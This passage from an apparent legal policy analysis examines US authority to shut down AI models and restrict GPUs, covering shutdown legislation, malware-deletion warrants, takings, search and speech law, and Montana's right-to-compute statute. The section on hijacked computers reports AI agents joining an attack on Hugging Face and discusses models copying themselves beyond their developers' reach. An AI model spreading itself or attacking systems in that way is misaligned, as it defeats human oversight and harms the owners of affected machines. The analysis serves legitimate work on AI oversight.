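Supporters of a standing power argue that the government should have legal authority in place before an emergency. If a model were attacking hospitals, officials might have only hours to act, and a company might refuse to obey an order of doubtful legality. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the Kill Switch Act, points out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Anthropic showed in June that it could withdraw a hosted model within hours, but stopping customers from using a model is easier than stopping a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

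Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for this in an essay earlier that month, with protections against political favouritism. A large company may find such a process easier to bear than a small rival would, but the government had just used a cruder form of this power against Anthropic.

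The main objection is that officials could use the power to punish companies they dislike. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk when the June letter arrived. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called the decision "haphazard" because the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials cared more about hurting Anthropic than about the model's risks.

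None of this proves a political motive. The Amazon report existed, and Fable had been on sale for only three days, so officials may simply have reacted quickly to that model. But a secret letter with no published standard makes it very difficult to tell a hurried safety decision from a political one. That uncertainty is itself harmful, because other companies have to guess what might provoke a similar letter.

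Trump's executive order of June 2 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but AI companies seem to have felt pressure to cooperate anyway. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it did not launch the model broadly until officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June order worked as an implicit threat. The center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion about the order.

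A shutdown power can do harm even when officials use it in good faith. The security experts who supported Anthropic warned that the controls kept defenders from using the best models to find and fix flaws. An industry source told Axios that foreign customers may hesitate to depend on a product that Washington can withdraw (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The Kill Switch Act's graduated measures would reduce some of this harm if companies built them well enough for officials to choose a measure short of a shutdown.

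The government has already shown that it can get a model withdrawn on uncertain authority. A statute with clear triggers and quick review would probably be an improvement, even for people who distrust the officials who would use it. It would help much less if the government could still bypass it, and nothing in the Kill Switch Act would stop the Commerce Department from sending another is-informed letter when no covered incident had occurred, or when it wanted to avoid the D.C. Circuit.

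The Center for American Progress proposes that disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override apply to any order restricting a model, "regardless of the authority used". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress define each agency's role and put the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of evaluating models. Together, the two proposals would require officials to present a technical body's evidence in court, whichever law they used. Congress could also make the new procedure the only way to order a domestic shutdown, but presidents of either party would probably resist giving up their older powers.

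## Warrants to alter privately owned computers

A shutdown order requires a company to act, so it doesn't help if no company controls the machines. Federal judges can also authorise the FBI to act on the machines directly. Since 2021 they have repeatedly let it delete malware that hackers had installed on private computers. The owners had done nothing wrong and usually learned of the deletion only afterwards, but they had little reason to object to losing malware.

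### One judge for the whole country

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs federal search warrants. Until December 2016, it normally let a judge issue a warrant only for property in the judge's own district. This made it hard to act against botnets, networks of hacked computers that criminals control remotely. The Justice Department complained in *Ensuring Botnets Are Not "Too Big to Investigate"* that investigators might have to apply for identical warrants in all 94 federal districts at once.

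The amended rule, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, lets one magistrate judge authorise remote access to computers in other districts in two situations. The first is when someone has used technology to conceal where the computer is. The second is when an investigation under section 1030(a)(5) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, involves damaged computers in at least five districts. "Damage" includes any impairment of a system's integrity, so installing malware is enough.

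The amendment changed where agents apply for a warrant, but they must still show probable cause. They can still seize only evidence, contraband, the proceeds of crime, or property that someone used or meant to use in a crime. They normally have 14 days to carry out the warrant. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2015), which drafted the change, left the courts to decide how precisely a warrant must describe the computers.

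Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant and a receipt, and may do so electronically. The owner has no right to a hearing first, and a judge can delay the notice where a statute allows it, generally for up to 30 days. Anyone who believes a seizure was unlawful can ask the court to return the property.

### Operations from 2021 to 2026

The Justice Department announced the first large deletion in April 2021. Hackers had broken into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells, scripts that let an outsider control a server. Many owners removed the scripts, but hundreds of servers still had them at the end of March.

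Two operations on home and small-office routers followed. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, Chinese state hackers had used one group of routers, the KV Botnet, to hide attacks on critical infrastructure. In February 2024, the department announced that Russian military intelligence had used the other group, which was infected with Moobot malware, to steal passwords.

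In January 2025 the Justice Department reported that it had deleted PlugX, a Chinese-backed hacking tool, from Windows computers, using nine warrants over about five months. In April 2026 it announced Operation Masquerade, which corrected settings that Russian military intelligence had changed on routers in more than 23 states.

| Operation | What the FBI changed | What it left alone | How owners learned of it |
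|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange servers, 2021 (hundreds) | Copied and deleted one group's web shells | The original security holes and any other malware | FBI email, sent directly or through internet providers |
| KV Botnet, 2023–24 (hundreds of routers) | Deleted the malware and temporarily blocked its communications | Normal functions, users' content and other malware | Direct or provider notices, plus public announcements |
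| Moobot, 2024 (hundreds of routers) | Copied and deleted malicious and stolen files; temporarily blocked remote management | Normal functions and users' own content | Notices through providers |
| PlugX, 2024–25 (about 4,258 computers and networks) | Deleted the malware | Normal functions and users' content | Notices through providers |
| Masquerade, 2026 (routers in more than 23 states) | Collected evidence about the hackers, reset network settings and closed the hackers' way in | Normal functions and users' content | Notices through providers |

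The latest operation targeted Gootloader, malware that gave ransomware gangs access to victims' computers. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) says officials removed it with court authorisation from more than 100 servers and seized domain names the criminals used. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security group, is helping to notify victims. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, so the operation mainly attacked the network that spread it.

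Officials can sometimes disrupt a botnet without accessing the victims' computers. In an operation against the Sality botnet, announced around the start of September 2026, officials seized domains while a security company diverted the botnet's traffic, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

The Justice Department has not reported that any of these operations broke an owner's computer, but it is the only source for most of these results. It tested the router and PlugX operations beforehand. Most of the problems it reported involved incomplete protection. The Exchange servers stayed vulnerable until their owners installed Microsoft's fix. Restarting a KV Botnet router undid the FBI's blocks and left the router open to reinfection, as did resetting a Moobot router without changing its default password. During a 2024 operation against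 a botnet of more than 200,000 devices worldwide, the hackers tried and failed to stop the FBI, according to the department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*.

Notice may be the weakest protection in practice. It often depends on an internet provider forwarding a message, and a customer could easily mistake an unexpected email about the FBI for a scam.

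### Whether deleting code is a seizure

In its application for a KV Botnet warrant, the Justice Department argued that agents could seize the routers as instruments of crime because hackers had damaged them by installing malware and then used them to commit more crimes. The owners' innocence did not matter, it said, because the Supreme Court held in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) that police may search the property of someone they do not suspect. The department treated deleting the malware as a seizure that needed a warrant because it interfered with the owners' control of their routers.

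Under the application, the FBI would not take any physical property, collect the content of communications or remove other malware. The FBI also asked to delay notice for up to 60 days, twice the usual limit, because an early warning might help the hackers hide evidence or regain control.

Schwarz, a former cybercrime prosecutor, argues in *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice* that Rule 41 exists to gather evidence, not to clean computers. Schwarz adds that deleting files from someone's server without permission would normally be a crime under the same hacking law the FBI was enforcing. That law exempts "lawfully authorized" police activity, but the exemption depends on whether Rule 41 authorises the deletion.

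Rule 41 also lets agents seize contraband and the tools of a crime, so the first point is too strong. But changing a router's settings is harder to describe as seizing information. No appellate court seems to have ruled on the theory, probably because the owners are glad to have the malware removed and the hackers avoid American courts. The theory therefore rests mainly on approval by magistrate judges who heard only the government's side.

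Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, supports the operations but worries that if a warrant can authorise deleting malware, a wider version of the rule could authorise deleting almost any code that prosecutors call illegal, such as file-sharing software. He wants Congress to replace these warrants with a statute that covers only devices hijacked from innocent owners, bars agents from interfering with a device's legitimate functions or copying other data, and requires them to report the results to the court. The statute would also let judges get independent technical advice, which seems especially useful when nobody in the courtroom represents the owners.

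### Orders that make a company help

A court can also order someone else to act. In 2014 the government used laws against fraud and illegal interception to make internet registries block the domain names criminals used to control the Gameover Zeus botnet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024). If no specific law covers the help investigators need, they may turn to the All Writs Act.

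The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction. A court can use it to carry out a power it already has, such as the power to issue a warrant, but not to gain power over a new subject.

The main precedent is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI was investigating an illegal gambling business and had a court order for a pen register, a device that records the numbers someone dials. The phone company refused to provide some of the lines the FBI needed to install it discreetly. The Supreme Court upheld the order to help by five votes to four, relying on three main considerations:

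- The company was not too far removed from the case, because the suspects were using its network.
- The order did not burden it unreasonably. The company used pen registers in its own business, and the government would pay for the help.
- The FBI had no other practical way to carry out the surveillance.

The Court also found that the order was consistent with Congress's intent. In 1985, it added that courts cannot use the Act to bypass a statute that specifically addresses the matter.

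In 2016 the government tried to extend this precedent much further. After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the FBI could not unlock the man's work iPhone. His employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to the search. On February 16 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply software that would remove the phone's protections against repeated passcode guesses.

Apple would have had to write that software, whereas the phone company only had to use equipment it already had. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that this was an unreasonable burden, that the tool would endanger other customers, and that forcing it to write code violated its right to free speech. The government replied that Apple was closely connected to the phone because it controlled which software the phone would accept.

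No appeals court ruled on the dispute. The day before a hearing in March, the government said it might have found another way into the phone, and a week later it withdrew its request. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge had refused to order Apple to unlock a phone, holding that courts could not use the Act to exercise a power that Congress had considered and not granted. The government appealed, but dropped the case when someone gave it the passcode.

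An order requiring NVIDIA to write firmware that disables a customer's GPU would raise the same unsettled question as the Apple case. It might be harder to justify, because the firmware would also stop the owner's lawful work. Courts could more easily order an issuer to withhold the next renewal of an offline licence, because the issuer, like the phone company, would already have the means to do it. A law requiring licensing functions in chips could therefore make the All Writs Act more useful to prosecutors, even if Congress had not intended that. Congress could prevent this by specifying when courts may order an issuer to refuse renewal.

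### An AI model on hijacked computers

The existing warrants would work best against an AI model that had spread to computers without their owners' permission. Such a spread is no longer far-fetched, since about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). If agents like these copied themselves onto thousands of private machines, investigators could argue that the copies had damaged the machines as malware does, and ask one judge for a warrant to delete them.

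It is less clear whether anyone would have committed the necessary crime. Section 1030(a)(5) applies to people who knowingly send damaging code or intentionally break into a computer. If a model escaped by accident, there may be no such person. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) expects that prosecutors will have to address how the hacking law applies to AI intrusions. An executive order in June told them to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, but it does not settle what happens when nobody intended the break-in.

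Investigators could probably still get a warrant at the start, because they need only probable cause and could rarely rule out a human attacker. Hugging Face stopped the July attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own AI agents four days later. Once investigators knew that no human had intended an attack, the next warrant might be harder to justify. Congress could fix this by letting judges issue warrants to remove unauthorised AI software even if no person had committed a crime.

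Finding the copies could be a bigger obstacle than getting a warrant. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down a model is relatively simple while it is confined to data centres, but much more difficult once it has spread to personal computers. In Perez's analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, people who might have stopped an agentic system but did not mostly lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority. This is only rough evidence, because two language models classified the incidents and it is difficult to judge what could have happened.

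### A model the owner chose to run

The rule that supports the botnet warrants would not apply if thousands of people downloaded a dangerous open-weight model and ran it on their own GPUs. That rule covers computers damaged without authorisation, and these owners would have installed the model themselves. If some owners hid their locations, agents could use the rule for concealed computers, which is not limited to hacking cases. For the other owners, agents would need warrants from judges in each district, as they did for botnets before 2016.

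Agents would also need a crime to base the warrant on, and no federal law makes it illegal simply to run a powerful model. Fraud or theft could provide that basis, regardless of how dangerous the model is. If an owner uses a model to commit fraud, the computer is an instrument of that crime, and agents can seize it with an ordinary warrant. To keep it permanently, the government would have to use forfeiture, either after a conviction or through a separate lawsuit. If the weights were stolen from their developer, they are proceeds of a crime, and agents could seize copies from people who had chosen to download them.

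Congress could ban possession of certain weights, which would make them contraband. Edgar's concern would then be realistic, because the government would have a legal reason to delete software that people wanted to keep. But prosecutors would still need separate warrants for most owners unless the rule also changed.

Deletion would also work less well against AI models than against malware, because someone who wants a model can restore it from a backup or download it again. Router owners can reverse the FBI's changes too, but few have any reason to. A warrant lets officers delete the model but does not forbid the owner to reinstall it, so the government would also need an injunction or a criminal penalty. An owner who had done nothing illegal could lose months of work customising the model, and a court could order that work returned only if the agents had kept a copy.

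Disabling the GPU would be more effective but would have a weaker legal basis. The rule on remote access covers storage media and electronic information, not processors. A court might also treat disabling a GPU as seizing hardware, which the KV Botnet warrant expressly ruled out. In that case, agents would normally have to tell the owner promptly, because the statute that allows delayed notice generally requires the warrant to exclude such seizures.

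Seizing the computer in person is still the clearest lawful way to stop an owner from using a model to commit crimes. This could work against a few dozen known machines, but not against thousands of unknown ones. *The Closing Window* suggests that authorities might contain a model shared only within a limited group, but would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy.

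## Constitutional limits and right-to-compute laws

Congress could pass a law that clearly allowed officials to slow, track or confiscate GPUs, which would avoid the lack of statutory authority that defeated the broadcast flag. Owners could still challenge the law under the Constitution. These challenges would rarely block a carefully written safeguard altogether, but they could force the government to compensate owners, get a warrant before using data from the safeguard, or give owners a hearing.

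### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the same rule applies to the states. A taking is lawful if the government pays, so an owner who wins a takings claim usually gets money rather than the property back.

Courts are strictest about physical takings. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a New York law that made landlords let cable companies attach equipment to their buildings. The equipment took up very little space, but the Court held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking however much it benefits the public. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court confirmed that the government must also pay when it takes movable goods, in this case part of raisin growers' crops. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court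 held that California had committed a physical taking by letting union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year.

Courts normally apply a more flexible test to rules that limit how owners use property they keep. The test comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. Courts consider how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the owner's investment expectations, and what kind of action the government has taken. They have no formula for combining these factors, and the government usually wins, as it did in *Penn Central*. In 1915, the Supreme Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard even though the owner said doing so would cut the land's value from $800,000 to $60,000.

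*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) created an exception for land. A rule that removes all economically beneficial use is automatically a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already limited the owner's title in that way. But the Court added that owners of personal property (movable goods) should expect less protection and know that a new rule might make their goods worthless, because states have traditionally regulated commerce closely. It cited *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), which had upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, even those that traders had acquired lawfully before the ban. The traders could still keep the objects or charge people to see them.

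The remark in *Lucas* may not apply well to GPUs. The Court qualified it with the words "at least if the property's only economically productive use is sale". A GPU's main productive use is computation, so its owner could argue that the Court meant only goods held for sale.

### Bump stocks and other goods banned after purchase

The closest rulings concern bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used them to kill 58 people. Maryland and the federal government then banned them, including those people already owned, without offering compensation.

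Maryland made possession punishable by up to three years in prison. The law allowed existing owners to keep their devices if the federal firearms agency, ATF, authorised them, but ATF had no power to do so and returned the applications. In *Maryland Shall Issue, Inc. v. Lawrence Hogan* (2020), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the owners' claim by two votes to one. The majority held that Maryland had not physically taken the devices, because owners did not have to hand them to the state or to anyone else, and that the *Lucas* rule protected only land. The court did not consider *Penn Central* because the owners had not based their claim on it.

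Judge Richardson, dissenting, pointed out that the owners had to destroy their bump stocks, abandon them, surrender them or send them out of Maryland. In his view, the state had forced them out of possession, which is a taking whether or not officials end up with the devices. This seems a better description of what the owners lost, because they could no longer keep their bump stocks in Maryland, while the feather traders in *Andrus* lost only the right to sell.

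The federal ban came from a 2018 ATF rule that classified bump stocks as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or abandon them at an ATF office. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit held that the government owed the owners no compensation. It reasoned that Congress had banned new machine guns in 1986, before these devices existed, so the owners' title had always been subject to that ban and to any valid interpretation of it. ATF had earlier classified such devices as legal in ten letters, but it had warned in its handbook that it could correct a mistaken classification. The court left open whether an order to destroy goods is a physical taking, and when a safety purpose excuses the government from paying for a new ban on possession.

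*McCutchen* assumed that ATF had read the statute correctly. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that it had not, and the Court of Federal Claims, which hears compensation claims against the federal government, reopened a case brought by another group of owners. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (June 5, 2026), the claims court refused to dismiss a claim by Slide Fire, the company that once supplied the entire US market. Slide Fire says it had to destroy more than 85,000 bump stocks worth $350 to $1,200 each, a total of roughly $30 million to $102 million. The court treated the order to destroy them as a possible physical taking even though ATF did not take them away. It also let Slide Fire seek the cost of the destruction and compensation for its patents. The government can still contest the facts, and the Federal Circuit may disagree on appeal.

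The government normally owes compensation only for authorised acts, but the court relied on a 2024 precedent under which an agency's unlawful rule can still count as authorised for this purpose. Oddly, this means an owner who destroys goods to comply with a rule may recover money if the rule is invalid but gets nothing if it is valid.

Courts remain divided. Inverse Condemnation (2026), a blog about takings law, also lists a federal trial court's ruling that a state ban on bump stocks was not a taking. The Supreme Court could settle the question in *Duncan v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's ban on magazines that hold more than ten rounds. One of the two questions in the case is whether a state may dispossess people of lawfully acquired property without paying them, according to SCOTUSblog's *Duncan v. Bonta*. Michel & Associates' *Duncan v. Bonta Nears Historic Supreme Court Action*,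 a post by a law firm on the challengers' side, counts more than 20 times the justices put off deciding whether to hear the case. They have agreed to hear two cases on rifle bans, but only on whether people have a right to possess the rifles, according to Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/27/2026* (2026). The rulings in those cases may therefore not address compensation.

Whether a mandate predates the purchase of an AI chip could matter more than how strict the mandate is. When Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it let people keep those they already owned lawfully, partly to avoid a large compensation bill, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. A legislature could do the same by requiring an offline licence only in new chips, since every buyer would then acquire a chip already subject to the limit. A vague warning would not be enough, because *McCutchen* involved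 a specific ban on possessing defined devices, and the court distinguished it from broad legislation that lets an agency regulate in future. If Congress announced in 2027 that AI chips "may be subject to safety measures", it could not rely on that announcement to disable them without compensation in 2030.

### What a firm with 64 GPUs could recover

Suppose a firm in Ohio bought 64 data-centre GPUs for $30,000 each, or $1.92 million, before any mandate existed. Two years later, the GPUs would sell for $20,000 each, or $1.28 million. These invented prices show how much money could depend on the form of the government's action.

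| Government's action | Value left to the firm | Loss | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confiscates the GPUs | $0 | $1,280,000 | Physical taking; the government owes $1,280,000 |
| Orders the firm to destroy them | $0 | $1,280,000 | Compensation if courts follow *Modern Sportsman*; perhaps none if they follow the Fourth Circuit |
| Throttles them to 1% of full speed | $25,600, at $400 each for parts | $1,254,400 (98%) | *Penn Central* test; a serious claim that could still fail |
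| Throttles them by a fifth | $1,024,000 | $256,000 (20%) | Almost certainly nothing |
| Requires location reports | $1,280,000 | $6,400 to install, at $100 each | Almost certainly nothing |

If the government confiscated the GPUs, the firm would get their current market value, not the price it paid. It would not be compensated for lost profits. If each GPU earned $2 an hour, the firm would lose $3,072 in revenue every day, but courts treat such losses as consequences of the taking that the government does not have to pay for. If the firm had used the GPUs to commit fraud and a court ordered them forfeited, it would get nothing.

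The 1% throttle is the hardest case. Even if a court applied *Lucas* to movable goods, the firm would not have lost everything, and the Supreme Court has indicated that its automatic rule would not cover a 95% loss. The court would have to weigh the firm's loss and reasonable expectations against the government's safety purpose. The firm's claim would be weaker if it could restore full speed by obtaining a readily granted licence.

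The firm might challenge the tracking requirement by comparing a monitoring module to the cable equipment in *Loretto*. But the Court said in that case that it was not questioning laws that make landlords provide things like smoke detectors, which the landlord owns and controls. On that reasoning, requiring the firm to buy and install a module would probably be lawful, though requiring a sealed, government-owned box permanently inside the server would be riskier. Inspections are less of a problem, because *Cedar Point* exempted reasonable inspections that are a condition of a permit or licence.

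### Whether tracking a chip is a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. A search normally occurs when officials intrude on something a person reasonably expects to be private, even if they never touch it.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies obtained 127 days of phone-company records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Supreme Court ruled that they needed a warrant, even though the company held the records. People carry phones almost everywhere, so the records gave a nearly complete account of the suspect's movements.

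*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is more relevant to data centres because it concerned business records. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could be jailed. The Court struck this down because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before complying. It recognised an exception for a few closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, but refused to add hotels, even though governments have regulated them for centuries. Cloud companies would probably not qualify either. A law that let officials demand a cloud company's records would therefore need to let the company contest the demand before being penalised. An ordinary subpoena would meet this requirement.

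The best test of mandatory location reporting involved drones. Remote ID, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, requires most drones over 0.55 pounds to broadcast a serial number and the positions of the drone and its operator. Anyone nearby can read the signal on a phone. The rule also applies retroactively, so owners of older drones must add a broadcast module or fly only in approved areas. Operators may not turn the broadcast off, and if it fails in flight they must land as soon as practicable.

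Tyler Brennan and his drone shop, RaceDayQuads, argued that the FAA's drone identification rule amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. In *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule. The court reasoned that drone pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in flights that anyone can see, and that requiring owners to install a device is different from police monitoring it. The flights were also brief. An FAA survey had found that recreational pilots flew about seven times a month for a total of 94 minutes. The signal carried only about a mile, and the FAA had dropped an earlier plan to have companies log flights over the internet. Only the FAA could match a serial number to an owner, and only for aviation safety and security.

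The point about installation applies equally to chips, so requiring GPUs to be able to report their location would probably not be a search until someone used the function. The rest of the reasoning applies poorly to GPUs. The D.C. Circuit relied on Remote ID's exemption for indoor flights when it rejected Brennan's argument about privacy at home, but a GPU is almost always indoors. It may also run all day, and it would send its replies to a central server that could keep them all. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), which the D.C. Circuit cited on installation, the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to monitor a tracking device inside a private home.

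A GPU's location still reveals much less than a phone's, because a server does not follow its owner to a doctor or a political meeting. If a ping shows only that a gaming GPU is somewhere within 1,500 kilometres, it is hard to identify any private fact that officials have learned. Workload reports would be far more intrusive, since they could show when someone was at home and what they were doing. A court would probably accept a rough location check on a data centre but require a warrant for workload reports from a house. A legislature could improve its chances in court by copying the FAA's limits on storing data and on linking a device to its owner's name.

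The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those acting on its behalf, so NVIDIA can generally monitor customers under a contract unless officials are effectively behind the demand. The amendment also gives little protection to foreign companies with property abroad, under a 1990 Supreme Court decision about a search in Mexico. The Chip Security Act would therefore mostly avoid Fourth Amendment objections, since it applies only to exported chips, but the same checks on American owners in the United States would face them.

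### Weights, code and speech

Three appeals courts considered around the turn of the century whether computer code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that the rules unconstitutionally required permission to speak. That opinion is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a similar case brought by a law professor, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

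*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how limited First Amendment protection for code can be. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order to take the program down, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Such a rule must serve a substantial government interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary, which is a much easier test to meet than the one for rules that restrict speech because of its content.

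A court could reasonably treat publishing model weights like publishing code in *Junger*, because researchers share weights to study and improve one another's work, and a ban would stop that exchange. The opposing argument is that people can read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote and that hardly anyone can learn an idea from by reading. Most people who download weights want to run them. A court could accept both arguments and reach the same result as in *Corley*, giving the weights some protection while leaving the government considerable room to regulate what they do.

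Running a model raises a separate First Amendment question, because the user may be writing an essay or looking for information. The Supreme Court has struck down restrictions on the tools of expression, including a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983. But in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it let New York close a bookshop where customers engaged in prostitution, because the closure had nothing to do with books. An order to shut down a GPU being used to attack a hospital would look much more like the bookshop case. Courts have not agreed on whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death.

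The target of a restriction should therefore matter more than whether weights are speech in the abstract. Courts would probably uphold a throttle on all large computations, but they would strike down a ban on models that criticised the government. A rule against models that explain how to make a pathogen falls between these cases, because the danger lies in the content of the answers but the government would have an unusually strong reason for the rule.

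Requiring advance approval carries an extra constitutional risk. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that licensing speech requires a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. If courts treated the release of open weights as publishing, regulators could not leave an application unanswered for months under a law such as the proposed MONITOR Act. The government would reply that it was licensing a product, as it does with drugs.

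### Shutting down first and holding the hearing later

The Constitution's due process clauses generally entitle people to notice and a hearing before the government deprives them of property. That protection generally applies when the government makes a decision about one owner's machine. But a law or rule that applies to everyone does not require individual hearings, so the owners of a million GPUs could not each demand one before Congress imposed a throttle.

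*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) supplies the usual test. Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without an oral hearing. The Supreme Court considered how much he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. It held that written submissions were enough at first because he could get a full hearing later.

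If an official disabled a GPU because it had stopped responding to location checks, its owner could lose weeks of work. The chance of a mistake is considerable because networks fail, and a phone call or a visit would often explain the failure. Giving a day's warning would be a small burden on the government. If the same GPU were running a model that was breaking into hospital computer systems, the warning might give the owner time to copy the model elsewhere, and the balance would favour acting at once.

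The Supreme Court upheld this kind of emergency shutdown in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal law required inspectors to stop a mining operation immediately if it created an imminent danger to the public or a threat of serious environmental harm. A mine operator could request temporary relief, receive a decision within five days, and then go to court. The order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing near the mine. The Court held that the owner's hearing could come after the shutdown because the danger was urgent and review was prompt.

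The AI Kill Switch Act partly follows this approach, with a similar five-day deadline and access to the courts, but its shutdown orders would not expire. Another weakness is that an order requires a past incident but not a continuing danger. If a model caused deaths in March and officials shut it down in June, they would struggle to justify not giving the company a hearing first.

People who depend on a hosted model have less protection than its provider. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing when the government withdrew the home's certification, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A hospital that lost access to a hosted model to a shutdown order would probably have no right to a hearing either.

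Owners of seized hardware may also wait a long time. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Court held that people whose cars the police had seized for forfeiture were entitled to a timely forfeiture hearing, but not to an earlier hearing on whether they could have the car back in the meantime. A long wait would be costly for the firm in Ohio, whose 64 GPUs lost $640,000 in value in two years.

### Montana's right to compute

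A state can give computer owners more protection than the Constitution does, and Montana has done so. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Right to Compute Act on April 16, 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had passed a law protecting Bitcoin miners two years earlier.

Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Courts call this test strict scrutiny and apply it to laws that censor speech or discriminate by race. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) adds that the interest must be of the highest order and impossible to achieve by less restrictive means.

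This would change several of the results above. If Montana required a 20% throttle on every large GPU, the owners would almost certainly get no compensation under the Fifth Amendment, but they could argue that the state had to try a milder measure first, such as inspecting the few sites with thousands of GPUs. The state would have a much better chance of defending an order against one machine that was attacking a power station.

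The word "lawful" may weaken the Act. A state that criminalized running certain models could argue that people who ran them had no lawful purpose, so the test did not apply. A court might reject this argument as circular, because it would let the legislature avoid the test by banning an activity. No court seems to have ruled on the question yet.

The Act also imposes a duty on those who deploy AI that controls critical infrastructure, though legislators weakened it considerably before the bill passed. An earlier version from the Montana Legislature included a "shutdown" section that required deployers to ensure that they could disable such a system themselves. The enacted section, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), instead requires deployers to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, taking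 account of guidance such as the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The legislature also loosened the limits on government by dropping the earlier version's requirement that a compelling interest concern public health or safety. Under the final test, Montana could therefore rely on a different interest, such as preventing fraud, if a court found it compelling.

No other state appears to have followed Montana. New Hampshire came close with House Bill 1124, which ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* said would make it the second state with such a law. ALEC Action, which campaigns for limited government, complained that states had enacted more than 100 laws on AI and related technologies in 2025. The bill reached the Senate but ended in interim study, which keeps a proposal under discussion without enacting it. Citizens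 Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as not having become law.

Keith Ammon, the bill's lead sponsor, had also proposed amending New Hampshire's constitution to say that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", with no exception for compelling interests. The House rejected the amendment by voice vote in January 2026, according to LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026).

An amendment like that would have bound future legislatures, but Montana's statute does not. The Act's findings link the right to compute to property and free expression under Montana's constitution. Unless a court adopts that view, a later legislature can repeal the Act or override it with another law. The Act also has no force against the federal government. If Congress required every GPU in the country to carry an offline licence, owners in Montana would have the same constitutional arguments as owners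 in other states.

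## Models run on the owner's own hardware

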